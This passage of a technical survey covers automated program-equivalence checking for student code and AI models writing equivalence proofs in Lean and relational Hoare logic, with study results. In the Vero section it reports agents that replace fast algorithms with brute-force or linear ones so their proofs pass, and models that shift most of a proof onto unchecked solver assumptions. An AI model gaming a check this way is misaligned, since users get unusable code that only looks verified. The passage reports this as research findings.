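maxR(l):
    if l is empty:                 return -1
    if tail(l) is empty:           return head(l)
    if head(l) > maxR(tail(l)):    return head(l)
    otherwise:                     return maxR(tail(l))

maxT(l):
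    if l is empty:  return -1
    otherwise:      return best(tail(l), head(l))

best(l, m):
    if l is empty:  return m
    otherwise:      return best(tail(l), larger of m and head(l))
```

This version uses `best` where the student used `foldLeft`. Suppose a list starts with `h` and `k`, followed by the remaining elements `r`. Induction on `maxR` gives a hypothesis about the tail, for which `maxT` returns `best(r, k)`. For the whole list, `maxT` returns `best(r, m)`, where `m` is the larger of `h` and `k`. If `h` is larger, the hypothesis about `best(r, k)` doesn't apply, which is the same problem we had with `sumA`.

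Stainless avoided this problem with `maxC`, the student program that drops the smaller of the first two elements before calling itself. The largest element so far is always at the head of the list, where it acts as an accumulator. If h > k, `maxC` calls itself on h followed by r. By the induction hypothesis, this call returns the same result as `maxT` on that list, which is best(r, h). `maxT` also returns best(r, h) on the whole list.

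Proving that `maxC` equals `maxR` is no harder. Let M be the largest element of r. In the main case, h > k, and an SMT solver can immediately confirm that the largest of h, k and M is the larger of h and M. Stainless used `maxC` to certify fifteen submissions to this exercise, including `maxT`, that could not be proved equal to the reference directly.

Chains like these depend on termination. Total equivalence is transitive, but partial equivalence may not be, because an intermediate program that never returns is partially equivalent to every program and would connect any candidate to any reference. Stainless rules this out by proving termination first. With REVE or RVT, the user has to check separately that the intermediate programs terminate.

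The programs must also agree on which inputs are allowed. In a later study, one student's function for the greatest common divisor was correct for non-negative numbers but did not state that restriction. If this function were used as a reference, the checker could reject correct programs because they differ from it on negative numbers.

### Finding the intermediate programs automatically

Stainless selected `isSortedB` and `maxC` automatically. It takes a set of submissions and adds each one it certifies to its list of references. For every new candidate, it first checks the function's argument and return types and runs the candidate on all the counterexamples collected from other submissions. If the candidate passes, Stainless compares it with up to three references. Each comparison can take up to four attempts, since either program can be the template, with or without helper matching. Stainless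 retries the undecided candidates until a complete round produces nothing new.

The system ranks references higher when they have led to proofs and lower when they have led to timeouts. It made 920 comparisons for the 216 submissions on finding the largest element, rather than the 23,220 needed to compare every pair. When Milovančević and Kunčak stopped penalising timeouts, the system no longer found `maxC` and lost 15 proofs.

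An instructor can also supply several references from the start. For adding unary numbers, Milovančević and Kunčak wrote four, which recurse on either the first or the second number, with or without an accumulator. For summing f(i) between two limits, their two main references start from opposite ends. All the references have to be correct, because the system treats them as trusted. It would be safer to write one trusted reference and have the checker prove the others equal to it, where it can.

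### Results on 3,808 student programs

The evaluation covered 3,808 programs whose termination Stainless had proved. The system proved or disproved equivalence for 3,292 of them, or 86%. It proved 2,878 of the 3,361 correct programs equivalent to a reference and found counterexamples for 414 of the 420 wrong ones. The remaining 27 programs were for the assignment on composing functions, which Stainless could not evaluate. Without them, the rate would be 87%.

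All six of the wrong programs it missed came from the `lambda` assignment, in which students check whether expressions in a small formal language are well formed. That assignment and `natmul`, on multiplying unary numbers, together account for three quarters of the timeouts. In `natmul`, students can recurse on either factor and call an addition function that recurses on either of its own arguments, and even seven references did not cover these combinations well.

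Milovančević and Kunčak also switched off parts of the system to see how much each contributed. As noted earlier, the system proved none of the correct programs without functional induction. The table shows the results without helper matching and the results with only one reference, for the assignments where either change made a difference. The percentages include wrong programs that the system refuted.

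| Assignment | References | Full system | No helper matching | One reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `natmul`: multiply unary numbers | 7 | 62% | 8% | 21% |
| `lambda`: check expressions | 4 | 71% | 16% | 40% |
| `uniq`: remove repeated elements | 4 | 81% | 21% | 50% |
| `natadd`: add unary numbers | 4 | 93% | 93% | 41% |
| `formula`: evaluate formulas | 1 | 97% | 14% | 97% |
| `sigma`: sum f(i) between limits | 3 | 97% | 95% | 82% |

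The programs in `natmul`, `lambda`, `uniq` and `formula` have recursive helpers. Without helper matching, the percentages for these four assignments count only wrong programs that the system refuted, so all 1,287 of their proofs depended on helper matching. Based on the percentages, with one reference per assignment the system would have made roughly 750 fewer decisions than its 3,292, and the overall rate would have fallen from 86% to about 67%.

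Programs with a single function are much easier. Milovančević and Kunčak report a 96% success rate for these on a poster about the work. The rate was 79% in the four assignments with recursive helpers.

### A trial in a live course

In *Formal Autograding in a Classroom*, Milovancevic, Bucev and Wojnarowski (2025) describe what happened when they and their colleagues used the same checker in a course with about 400 students. The figures here come from the preprint, which has "(Experience Report)" at the end of its title. The published abstract gives no counts, so the final numbers may differ.

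The 201 students who agreed to take part submitted 709 different files for four optional exercises. About a third could not be processed, mostly because they did not compile with Stainless, which the students couldn't run on their own computers. With one reference for each exercise, the others that passed the initial safety checks had these results:

| Exercise | Proved correct | Counterexample | Timeout |
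|---|---|---|---|
| `gcd`: greatest common divisor | 3 | 8 | 42 |
| `drop`: remove every nth element of a list | 14 | 169 | 70 |
| `prime`: test whether a number is prime | 1 | 40 | 22 |
| `infix`: eight operators on true and false, without recursion | 42 | 2 | 0 |

The three recursive exercises produced 18 proofs and 134 timeouts, so the checker certified only 12% of the programs for which it had found no counterexample, compared with 85% in the 2023 study. The counterexamples were still useful, and several students reported that the checker had found bugs their local tests missed.

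After the course, the instructors compared every pair of programs that Stainless had certified or timed out on, and grouped those it could prove equal. For `gcd`, this gave one group of 7 programs, including the reference, and one of 27. Another 12 programs matched nothing. The two groups use different versions of Euclid's algorithm:

```
gcdR(a, b):
    if a = b:   return a
    if a > b:   if b = 0, return a; otherwise return gcdR(a - b, b)
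    otherwise:  if a = 0, return b; otherwise return gcdR(a, b - a)

gcdW(a, b):
    if b = 0:   return a
    otherwise:  return gcdW(b, a mod b)
```

The reference `gcdR` subtracts, while the larger group takes remainders, as `gcdW` does. Stainless proved equivalence for none of the 189 pairs with one program from each group. If the instructors had supplied `gcdW` as a second reference and let the checker use intermediate programs, it could have certified 33 of the 45 student programs instead of 3.

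Some of the 12 unmatched programs used an approach nobody else had chosen. Others went unmatched because of the tools' limits. Two students, for example, wrote the same slow algorithm, which counts down until it reaches a number that divides both inputs. Each student's helper takes the two inputs and the next number to try. On inputs 6 and 6 with 4 as the next number, one helper returns 6 because the inputs are equal, and the other counts down to 3. Neither program ever calls its helper with those arguments, but Stainless can only match helpers that agree on every allowed input, so it could not prove the programs equal.

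Another student's program computes the remainder r of a divided by b, then calls itself on (a − r) / (a / b) and r, where a / b rounds down. The first expression equals b. With a = 17 and b = 5, for example, it is (17 − 2) / 3 = 5. The program therefore makes the same recursive calls as `gcdW`, but a prover must first prove this equality. Stainless, REVE and RVT all timed out.

### Why the classroom results were so much worse

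The preprint attributes the low success rate to having only one reference per exercise. That was probably important, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 system would still have decided about 67% of its programs with one reference.

In the course, Stainless graded each submission on its own as it came in. The 2023 system could search hundreds of submissions for intermediate programs, even in its one-reference test. Having other submissions to search can matter a lot. In the `gcd` groups, most of the students' programs could be linked to each other but not to the reference.

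The exercises also differed. Many of the 2023 assignments were about lists, trees or formulas, where the natural recursion is on the parts of the data. Two of the three recursive classroom exercises were about integers, and a function on integers can subtract, divide or count in either direction. Even in `drop`, students could count up to n or down from n, and the two approaches formed separate groups of 17 and 7.

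The way the trial counted submissions may also have lowered the rate. A student got zero points until Stainless found a proof, so someone with a correct program had a reason to keep changing it. Each version that timed out counted as a separate submission, while a student could stop once Stainless certified their program. Some of the programs that timed out may have been wrong.

The lower figure is the better guide for a user with one reference and one independently written candidate. The 86% figure applies to a large set of short programs with several references, after someone has dealt with termination.

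### When the algorithms are different

Functional induction is hard to apply to `gcdR` and `gcdW` because one remainder operation can replace any number of subtractions. From (17, 5), `gcdW` goes directly to (5, 2), while `gcdR` goes through (12, 5) and (7, 5) to reach (2, 5). No fixed number of unfoldings brings the two programs to the same call on all inputs.

Erkok does prove the equivalence, though, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.TP.GCD*, using SBV, a Haskell library that uses SMT solvers. The main lemma is that gcd(a, b) = gcd(a + b, b), where gcd is the remainder version. Erkok first proves that this version returns the largest number that divides both inputs. Any number that divides a and b also divides a + b, and any number that divides a + b and b also divides a. The pairs (a, b) and (a + b, b) therefore have the same common divisors, including the greatest.

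The rest of the proof is an induction on the subtraction version. If a > b > 0, the function calls itself on a − b and b. By the induction hypothesis, that call returns gcd(a − b, b), which equals gcd(a, b) by the lemma. If b > a > 0, the argument is the same with a and b exchanged, which requires another lemma, gcd(a, b) = gcd(b, a). Ordinary induction is therefore strong enough once a person has supplied the lemmas, and the timeouts on `gcd` were failures to find a proof. Erkok notes that the solver still ran without finishing on the simple proof that gcd(a, b) = gcd(b, a) until the individual steps were written out.

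In *Program Equivalence for Assisted Grading of Functional Programs (Extended Version)*, Clune, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2020) present Zeus, a tool that breaks down two programs side by side and uses an SMT solver to check whether the corresponding pieces agree. Zeus can prove that two versions of mergesort written in different styles are equivalent, but not that mergesort is equivalent to quicksort. Clune and colleagues intended this, because a teacher would want to give different feedback on different algorithms.

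A person would prove that both sorting programs return the input's elements in non-decreasing order. A list of numbers has only one such arrangement, so the results must be equal. Erkok's proof works similarly, since two numbers have only one greatest common divisor. When the algorithms have little in common, the practical approach is often to find a property that fully determines the result and prove that both programs satisfy it. This requires writing a specification, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary.

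### What each kind of difference requires

The table lists common ways a candidate can differ from its reference, roughly from easiest to hardest. The success rates come from different sets of programs, so they show only roughly how difficulty increases. For example, some of the programs with different helpers also differ in their recursion.

| How the candidate differs | What the proof needs | How often tools succeeded |
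|---|---|---|
| Neither program is recursive | A single question to an SMT solver | 42 proofs and no timeouts on `infix` |
| Same recursion, with reordered branches or rewritten conditions | Functional induction | 404 of 406 correct programs for filtering a list, mirroring a tree and searching a tree |
| Same recursion, divided into different helpers | Helper matching and an induction for each recursive pair | 1,287 of 1,701 correct programs in four assignments |
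| Recursion on another argument or from the other end | A reference for each variant, or a lemma | On `natadd`, 93% decided with four references and 41% with one |
| An accumulator in place of plain recursion | A generalised claim or an intermediate program | 15 programs certified with the help of `maxC` |
| Several recursive functions applied one after another | A lemma about how they interact | 161 of 270 benchmark tasks for the tool by Sun and colleagues |
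| A different algorithm | A mathematical fact about the result | None of 189 `gcd` pairs automatically; proved by Erkok with hand-written lemmas |

### What this means for AI-written code

No published study appears to have run any of these checkers on a large set of AI-written recursive programs, so we can only use the results on student code to estimate how well the checkers would do.

The classroom result is a reason for caution about checking code that an AI system writes only from a description of the task. A model asked for a greatest common divisor will probably write `gcdW`, as most of the students did, and a checker with `gcdR` as its only reference will time out. AI-written programs are also likely to be larger than the 2023 assignments, which averaged 28 lines and two functions.

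The system in *Clustering Framework for Scala Programming Assignments Based on Stainless* (Cui, 2024) automatically rewrote student submissions from a University of Edinburgh course into the part of Scala that Stainless supports. This worked for an average of 96% of the submissions to each exercise. The exceptions mostly used features such as floating-point numbers or functions with side effects.

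Stainless then tried to group submissions that behave identically. It got the number of groups right for 13 of the 18 short exercises. For reversing a list, it found 7 groups instead of 2, probably because some students used an accumulator and others didn't. On four harder exercises, which included an interpreter and a type checker for a small language, Stainless did not finish within half an hour. It finished only after Cui simplified the data types and eliminated recursive calls. Comparing the code for each kind of expression separately then resolved the remaining timeouts on the type checker. On one of the four exercises, Cui's rewriting made Stainless separate some equivalent programs. Stainless never grouped programs that behaved differently.

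AI systems have an advantage over students in that the user can tell them how to write the program. The user can list the language features that the checker supports, and such a list might have helped with many of the classroom submissions that Stainless could not process. The user can also include the reference in the prompt and ask the model to keep its helpers, argument order and recursion scheme. If the model does, the candidate falls into one of the first few rows of the table, where proofs usually succeed.

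The user can also ask the model for many versions of the program. In the student studies, intermediate programs turned up by chance among other people's submissions, but a model can easily write 20 variants of one function. Nobody has to trust these variants, because the checker proves that each program in the chain is equivalent to the next. It is unclear whether the variants would differ enough to help, since a model may keep producing the same textbook solution.

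A candidate meant to be faster than the reference needs a different recursion scheme. `maxR` may call itself twice on the tail, so it makes about a billion calls on an increasing list of 30 elements, and a candidate with the same recursion would be just as slow. It is better to start from the reference and change one thing at a time, proving each new version equal to the one before. The chain from `maxR` through `maxC` to `maxT` follows this method, and `maxT` goes through the list only once.

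Small steps can also make a change of algorithm easier to prove. To get from `gcdR` to `gcdW`, a model could first write a version that still subtracts but does all the subtractions for one remainder in a helper:

```
gcdI(a, b):
    if b = 0:   return a
    otherwise:  return gcdI(b, reduce(a, b))

reduce(a, b):
    if a < b:   return a
    otherwise:  return reduce(a - b, b)
```

`gcdI` and `gcdW` have the same recursion, and they are equal if reduce(a, b) = a mod b, which follows by induction on `reduce`. To prove that `gcdI` equals `gcdR`, we need two lemmas for non-negative inputs: gcdR(a, b) = gcdR(b, a), and gcdR(a, b) = gcdR(reduce(a, b), b) whenever b is positive. Both have short inductive proofs. With these lemmas, induction on `gcdI` completes the argument:

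```
gcdI(a, b)  =  gcdI(b, reduce(a, b))    by definition
            =  gcdR(b, reduce(a, b))    by the induction hypothesis
            =  gcdR(reduce(a, b), b)    by the first lemma
            =  gcdR(a, b)               by the second lemma
```

Unlike Erkok's proof, this one doesn't involve divisors. It still needs lemmas that a checker may not find on its own, so the model should supply them along with the code. There is no such obvious intermediate step between quicksort and mergesort, so it is probably easier to prove that both programs sort.

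The user should decide in advance how fast the final version has to be, then measure its speed. Otherwise, an AI agent rewarded for a completed proof may replace a hard algorithm with an easy one, as the next section discusses.

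## Having AI systems write the equivalence proofs

Given two programs and the claim that they match, a language model can write the whole proof, including the choice of induction, the lemmas and the steps in between, rather than just suggest lemmas to a solver. Nobody has to trust the model, because a small separate checker, such as Lean's kernel, accepts or rejects the proof.

### Attempt, error message, revision

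Models often get a long proof wrong at first, so they usually work in a loop. The model submits a proof, the proof assistant reports the steps that fail, and the model revises them.

Suppose a model tries to prove sumA(l, 0) = sumR(l) in Lean by induction on l, and unfolds both functions in the induction step. Lean rejects the attempt and prints what is left to prove:

```
ih : sumA t 0 = sumR t
⊢ sumA t h = h + sumR t
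```

The first line is the induction hypothesis, and the line after the ⊢ sign is the goal. This is the mismatch from the section on lemmas, and a model that recognises it will state the more general claim and try again:

```
theorem sumA_general (l : List Int) (a : Int) :
    sumA l a = a + sumR l := by
  induction l generalizing a with
  | nil => simp [sumA, sumR]
  | cons h t ih => simp [sumA, sumR, ih, Int.add_assoc]
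```

The last two lines prove the empty-list and non-empty-list cases. The command `simp` simplifies the goal using the definitions and facts in brackets. In the last line, these include the induction hypothesis and the associativity of addition.

Here the error message identifies the problem. In longer proofs it often doesn't, as *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) explains. Lean reports whether each step works, but a missing lemma or a bad way of dividing up the proof may cause trouble only many steps later.

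The EasyProver system runs on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and divides the search for a proof among many agents. An agent can delegate a lemma to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty context and returns only its result, so failed attempts don't fill up the first agent's context. The hardest proofs took more than 300 sub-agents. The agents can't change the statement they have to prove, and a separate program checks the finished file.

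### A test on 200 pairs of programs

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026), Wang, Miltner and Chen directly tested whether five models could write equivalence proofs. They gave the models 200 pairs of equivalent programs, 100 in each of two small languages. The programs use assignments, conditionals and while loops over integers, but no recursive functions, and the median pair has 42 statements.

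Wang and colleagues designed the two languages to be unfamiliar, so that models could not rely on familiar patterns. Both use odd symbols, such as □ for addition. The second language also inverts every condition, so a loop runs while its condition is false.

The proofs use *relational Hoare logic*, in which each statement compares a fragment of one program with a fragment of the other. A statement holds if, whenever the variables satisfy one relation beforehand, either both fragments run forever or both finish with the variables satisfying a second relation. For example, if y in one program is twice x in the other, y is still twice x after the first program adds 2 to y and the second adds 1 to x.

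To join two such statements, the model must ensure that the relation after the first pair of fragments implies the relation required before the next pair. A checker tests whether each step follows the proof rules, and the SMT solver cvc5 tests the implications. The final statement is that the two whole programs, started on equal inputs, either both run forever or both finish with equal outputs. If the reference always terminates, this is total equivalence.

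In a separate task, the models judged in ordinary prose whether each pair was equivalent. The table combines the results for both languages.

| Model | Correct verdict in prose | Proof accepted without feedback | Proof accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% |
| Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
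| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% |
| **All five** | **90.6%** | **56.4%** | **80%** |

Without feedback, the share of proofs accepted in each language ranged from 36% for Luna, in the language with inverted conditions, to 94% for Sol, in both languages. The models' prose verdicts are weak evidence of understanding, because every pair in the study was equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. In 377 of the 1,000 cases, a model gave the right verdict but no acceptable proof on its first attempt. The ability to work out a program's output didn't predict success at proofs either. Qwen got the outputs of both programs right for more than 90% of the pairs, but had the fewest proofs accepted.

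With feedback, a model could first correct formatting errors and try to prove claims it had left as assumptions. It then received a list of failed steps and could revise the proof up to twice. Some of the improvement probably came from fixing the format, since 58 of Opus's 200 first responses were malformed. Feedback also helped fix 125 of 159 proofs that had the right format and conclusion but contained an invalid step.

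The process also damaged some proofs. It led to an accepted proof in 303 of the 436 cases where the first attempt had failed, but the total number of accepted proofs rose by only 233, so about 70 cases that started with an accepted proof must have ended without one. Wang and colleagues note that replacing an assumption with a new sub-proof can introduce errors.

They also asked each model to judge individual claims from its own proofs. The models agreed with cvc5 almost 99% of the time, but they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that cvc5 had shown to be false. A single false claim can invalidate a proof, so a model's approval can't replace a check by cvc5.

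### Loop invariants and the Mandelbrot example

A proof about unbounded loops needs induction, just as a proof about recursion does. The model has to find a *loop invariant*, here a relation between the two programs' variables that holds every time both programs reach the top of their loops. REVE's coupling predicates are invariants of this kind, but REVE uses a solver to find them.

The induction step assumes that the invariant holds at the start of a round, just as a proof about recursive code assumes the induction hypothesis for a recursive call. The proof rule also requires that whenever the invariant holds, either both loops continue or both stop.

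An invariant, like an induction hypothesis, can be too weak. In one pair, the first loop computes a weight as counter × factor and the second as counter × 2. The factor is always 2, but GLM's invariant didn't include this fact. It allowed a counter of −3 and a factor of −1, which give weights of 3 and −6, so the induction step failed. These values never occur in a real run, but the step must hold for all values that the invariant allows.

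Wang and colleagues use a program for drawing the Mandelbrot set to show how a convincing argument in prose can hide such a gap. For each pixel in a row, the program repeatedly updates two numbers, x and y, and counts the steps until they get too large or a limit is reached. This is the reference:

```
x, y, m = 0, 0, 0;  px, total = 0, 0
while px < width:
    it = 0
    while it < maxit and m < bound:
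        x, y = x*x - y*y + cx, 2*x*y + cy
        m = x*x + y*y
        it = it + 1
    total = total + it
    cx = cx + 1;  px = px + 1
    if px < width:  x, y, m = 0, 0, 0
```

The candidate saves multiplications by keeping the squares of x and y in `xx` and `yy`:

```
x, y, xx, yy = 0, 0, 0, 0;  px, total = 0, 0;  first = 1
while px < width:
    if first = 0:  x, y, xx, yy = 0, 0, 0, 0
    it = 0;  mag = xx + yy
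    while it < maxit and mag < bound:
        y = (x+y)*(x+y) - xx - yy + cy
        x = xx - yy + cx
        xx, yy = x*x, y*y
        mag = xx + yy
        it = it + 1
    total = total + it
    cx = cx + 1;  px = px + 1
    first = 0
```

Sol and Opus both correctly answered that the programs are equivalent. They noticed that (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy, so the inner loops compute the same values. They also noticed that the reference resets x and y at the end of a pixel, while the candidate resets them at the start of the next one.

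But Opus's proof also contains the false claim that x and y are equal in the two programs whenever both reach the top of the outer loop. With cx = 1, cy = 0 and at most three steps per pixel, x goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 5 during the first pixel. At the top of the loop for the second pixel, the reference has already reset x to 0, while in the candidate x is still 5. Sol's proof doesn't contain this claim, but it also doesn't specify how the variables are related at that point, which its induction over the pixels depends on.

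A correct invariant says that the pixel number, the total and cx agree, and that one of three cases applies:

- **Before the first pixel**, x and y are 0 in both programs.
- **Between pixels**, x and y are 0 in the reference, and the candidate is about to reset them.
- **After the last pixel**, x and y have the same values in both programs.

The models couldn't skip this step in the proof format. Sol supplied a complete proof at once. Opus first assumed the whole relation between the outer loops, which covered 80% of the statements in the two programs, and needed two more rounds to derive it. Opus's false claim doesn't affect its verdict, and a reader could easily miss it, but the checker would have rejected it if Opus had stated it as an invariant.

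### Proofs that left most of the work to the solver

The format lets a model leave any claim as an explicit assumption, which cvc5 then checks. In their accepted first proofs, Sol left 16% of the program statements to assumptions, Opus 30%, GLM 77%, and Luna and Qwen 94% each. Of Qwen's 80 accepted first proofs, 50 derived no statements.

Feedback reduced GLM's share to 23%, but Luna and Qwen still assumed about three quarters. Sol and Luna both eventually produced an accepted proof in 146 cases. Sol's proof contained no assumptions in 93 of those cases, compared with 2 for Luna's.

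The assumptions matter because cvc5 doesn't use induction to check them. If an assumption contains a loop, cvc5 unrolls the loop between 10 and 80 times and normally uses 16-bit numbers, although integers in these languages have no size limit. A proof that assumes its loops are equivalent may therefore not cover runs that exceed these bounds. The study's choice of programs also helped models that assumed a lot. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs that a cvc5-based check had already found equivalent, so a model could often succeed by leaving much of the problem to the solver.

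The 80% overall acceptance rate therefore overstates how often the proofs cover every input. Only Sol and Opus regularly used the rule for loops in their first proofs. Users of this kind of system should require proofs that make no assumptions about loops, and should have the remaining implications checked for integers of the right size.

### How often AI provers succeed on code

On many benchmarks for proving properties of programs in Lean, the best systems now solve nearly everything. Ganguly and colleagues reported these results for EasyProver in October 2026:

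| Benchmark | Tasks | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 100% |
| NTP4VC, from industrial verification | 600 | 99.5% |
| CLEVER, tasks that work in a recent Lean version | 143 | 79% |
| Aegis, statements about translated Rust code | 2,000 | 52.7% |

A task counts as settled if the system proves or disproves the statement. Progress has been fast. The 2025 study that introduced VERINA reported a best result of 4.9%.

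Ganguly and colleagues built Aegis because the older benchmarks had become too easy. An AI agent wrote Rust solutions to LeetCode programming problems, the tool Aeneas translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 66.7% of those about problems LeetCode rates easy and 37.6% of those about hard problems. Some of the unproved statements may be false.

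Aegis statements are harder partly because they are about code as it runs. The translation includes every possible overflow and out-of-bounds array access, and the proof has to rule these out. One program sorts the elements at even and odd positions separately, and its proof file needed 336 lines to show only that the program never fails and returns a list of the right length, not that the result is sorted. EasyProver failed to prove that a 66-line merge sort with eight loops always finishes without an error.

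None of these benchmarks is mainly about equivalence. The closest statements in Aegis compare two runs of one program, for example on a list and on its reversal. The longest proof in the collection is of this type, and it took 1,167 lines for a 55-line program because it had to relate the two runs through six loop components. Proving that two different programs match also requires relating two runs, so the success rates for ordinary properties probably overstate how often AI systems can prove equivalence.

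### When the AI also writes the code

An AI system that has to write both the code and the proof can choose code that is easy to reason about. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) studied this with 43 software repositories translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. In one version of the task, the agent had to prove the specifications for existing code, and in the other it also had to write the code. A repository counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification within 90 minutes.

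The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 27 repositories when it wrote the code and 25 when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 and 10, respectively. No agent solved the hardest ten in either version. Newer models would probably do better.

Partial success was much more common. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications when it wrote the code, and the rest often needed an induction that the agent never found. In a smart-contract repository called piggybank, every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same 6. The 17 are about a single call to the contract, while the other 6 need an invariant because they are about every state the blockchain can reach through any sequence of calls.

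GPT-5.5 did find such a generalisation in another repository, where it had to prove that adding a batch of deposits gives the same result as adding them one by one. Induction on the batch failed at first because the induction hypothesis did not cover the state after the first deposit. GPT-5.5 strengthened the claim to include five facts about that state, for every possible starting state, and the induction then succeeded.

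#### Swapping the algorithm

One repository solves the assignment problem, which is to give each worker a different job at the lowest total cost. The original code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast, but proving that its answer is optimal requires a complicated invariant. Every agent that had to work with this code proved the same 12 of the 19 specifications. The other 7 were about optimality and bounds on the cost.

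When the agents were free to write the code, three of the four replaced the algorithm with one that tries every possible assignment and keeps the lowest-cost one. All three then proved all 19 specifications. The change makes the optimality proof an easy induction over the list of assignments, but with 15 workers the program has to try about 1.3 trillion of them. Ye and colleagues say the new code would be unusable in production.

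GPT-5.5 did something similar in a library of sorted lists. It replaced binary search, which halves the range at each step, with a search that checks the elements one by one. The new function calls itself on the tail of the list, so structural induction works. GPT-5.5 proved all 49 specifications this way, compared with 24 for the original code. The rules allow such changes because the specifications don't cover speed.

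#### When freedom hurts

Writing the code can also make the task harder. In the Huffman coding repository, Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications for the existing code but none when it had to write the code itself. It had left three functions empty, so the project didn't compile and no proof counted. GPT-5.5 did better when it wrote the code, proving all 127 specifications, compared with 92 for the existing code.

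In a repository for polynomial arithmetic, Opus wrote its own version of a function in the specification, so it had to prove that the two always return the same result. It got stuck on this proof, and 16 of the files it left behind contain the same claim, each with a different attempt at proving it. The proof would have been trivial if Opus had copied the specification's function exactly. Ye and colleagues found that agents generally settle on their code early and rarely go back to it when a proof fails.

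### What changes when the reference is fixed

Vero's agents mostly had to satisfy specifications. With a fixed reference, the candidate must return exactly the same results as the reference, but the agent can still choose a program that is easy to prove equivalent. The easiest is a copy of the reference, which Lean can confirm is equivalent in one line, and a slightly disguised copy is almost as easy. To guard against this, the user can fix the code before the proof starts, as well as measuring the candidate's speed as the previous section advised.

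Suppose the candidate is fixed too, and it uses the Hungarian algorithm while the reference tries every assignment. To prove that their costs are equal, the agent has to show that the Hungarian algorithm finds the lowest cost. The agents in Vero that had to work with this algorithm couldn't prove that in 90 minutes.

Several assignments can tie for the lowest cost, so the claim to prove should be that the AI-written program returns a valid assignment with the same cost as the reference's. For example, if two workers can each do either of two jobs at a cost of 1, both possible assignments cost 2. The two programs may return different ones, and a claim that they return the same assignment would then be false.

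An agent can still use its freedom well by writing simple versions as intermediate steps, as the previous section suggested. For sorted lists, it could first prove that the one-by-one search matches the reference, and then that binary search matches the one-by-one search. The second proof still needs an invariant about the range binary search has left to examine. But it is now a separate problem, so if the agent fails, the user knows which step is missing.

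### Proofs about real software

Several recent projects have used AI to prove things about larger programs, but few of their theorems say that two programs are equivalent.

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems, quoted on kirancodes.me, is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This would also be true if compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged, so the theorem doesn't show that lean-zip produces the same output as the standard zlib library. It also doesn't show that an optimised version matches a simple one, and it is unclear whether anyone has proved this separately.

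*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that a Claude agent tested lean-zip with 105 million runs on generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the compiled program itself, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs cover, one of them in the runtime system that Lean programs depend on.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports on the largest project, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library. They are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

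But a security property normally concerns one program and rules out a certain kind of failure. For example, a version of `sumA` that always returns 0 never reads outside its list, so it is safe in that respect, even though it doesn't match `sumR`. The project is good evidence that AI can write proofs on a very large scale, but it doesn't show how often AI can prove that a rewritten library behaves like the old one.

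Theorem has also worked on a problem much closer to equivalence, translating programs from Rocq to Lean. In its *lf-lean*, a tool generates the correctness theorem from the original Rocq code, which serves as the reference. A model then writes both the translation and the proof. Because the tool writes the theorem, the model can't choose one that is easier to prove.

Axiom describes a similar process for code already in use. It extracts a Lean model from the production code, writes or adopts a formal reference, and proves the two equivalent. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* also describes translating production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and proving that it meets formal specifications.

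Software keeps changing after the first proof, and each change can break existing proofs. AI is well suited to repairing them because the old proof usually shows what to do. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of the smart-contract language Move in 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, but a person still had to come up with new proof strategies. The models in the November study are several versions newer.

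## What a timeout means, and which equivalences cannot be proved

A checker can time out, with neither a proof nor a counterexample, for four reasons:

- The programs differ, but the tool has not reached an input that shows it.
- The programs are equal, but the proof needs a lemma that nobody has supplied.
- All the lemmas are there, but the solver can't complete one of the steps.
- The programs are equal, but the logic can't prove it, whatever the lemmas and however long the tool runs.

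A few experiments can usually show whether a timeout comes from a hidden difference between the two programs, a missing lemma or a difficult proof step. No general test can show that an equality is unprovable in the logic, although for ordinary code that is probably the rarest cause of a timeout.

### Finding the cause

Allowing more time after a timeout often doesn't help. Milovančević and Kunčak gave the SMT solver Z3 one second per query and noticed that longer limits did not improve their results. If a proof needs a lemma that the tool cannot generate, the solver keeps unfolding the same definitions until the time runs out.

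It makes more sense to look for a counterexample first, because finding one proves that the programs differ. The user can run both programs on small inputs, on inputs near any constants in the code and on very large numbers, or show both programs to a language model and ask for an input on which they differ. In the student study, only 6 of the 489 programs that timed out were wrong. A user with a single candidate should expect a higher error rate, because about 90% of the students' programs were correct to begin with and the system also tried each one on counterexamples collected from other students' mistakes.

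If no counterexample turns up, the next step is to break the proof into parts. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) describes ProofSaX, a tool that does this for the verification language Dafny, where a timeout doesn't show which part of a proof needs more help. A user can also find that part by temporarily assuming a suspected lemma. For `sumA`, the lemma would be sumA(l, a) = a + sumR(l). The original claim, sumA(l, 0) = sumR(l), then follows immediately, so the missing lemma caused the timeout. The user then removes the assumption and tries to prove the lemma, checking the empty list and the induction step separately if necessary.

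*Quokka* (2025) sorts failures in a similar way. Its system gets a loop invariant from a language model, has a verifier check it, and tries to prove the goal with it. The verifier may refute the invariant, or it may time out on the invariant, the goal, or both. A timeout on the goal alone suggests that the invariant is too weak. A timeout on the invariant suggests that proving it requires a separate lemma or that the solver is taking too long on an easy step.

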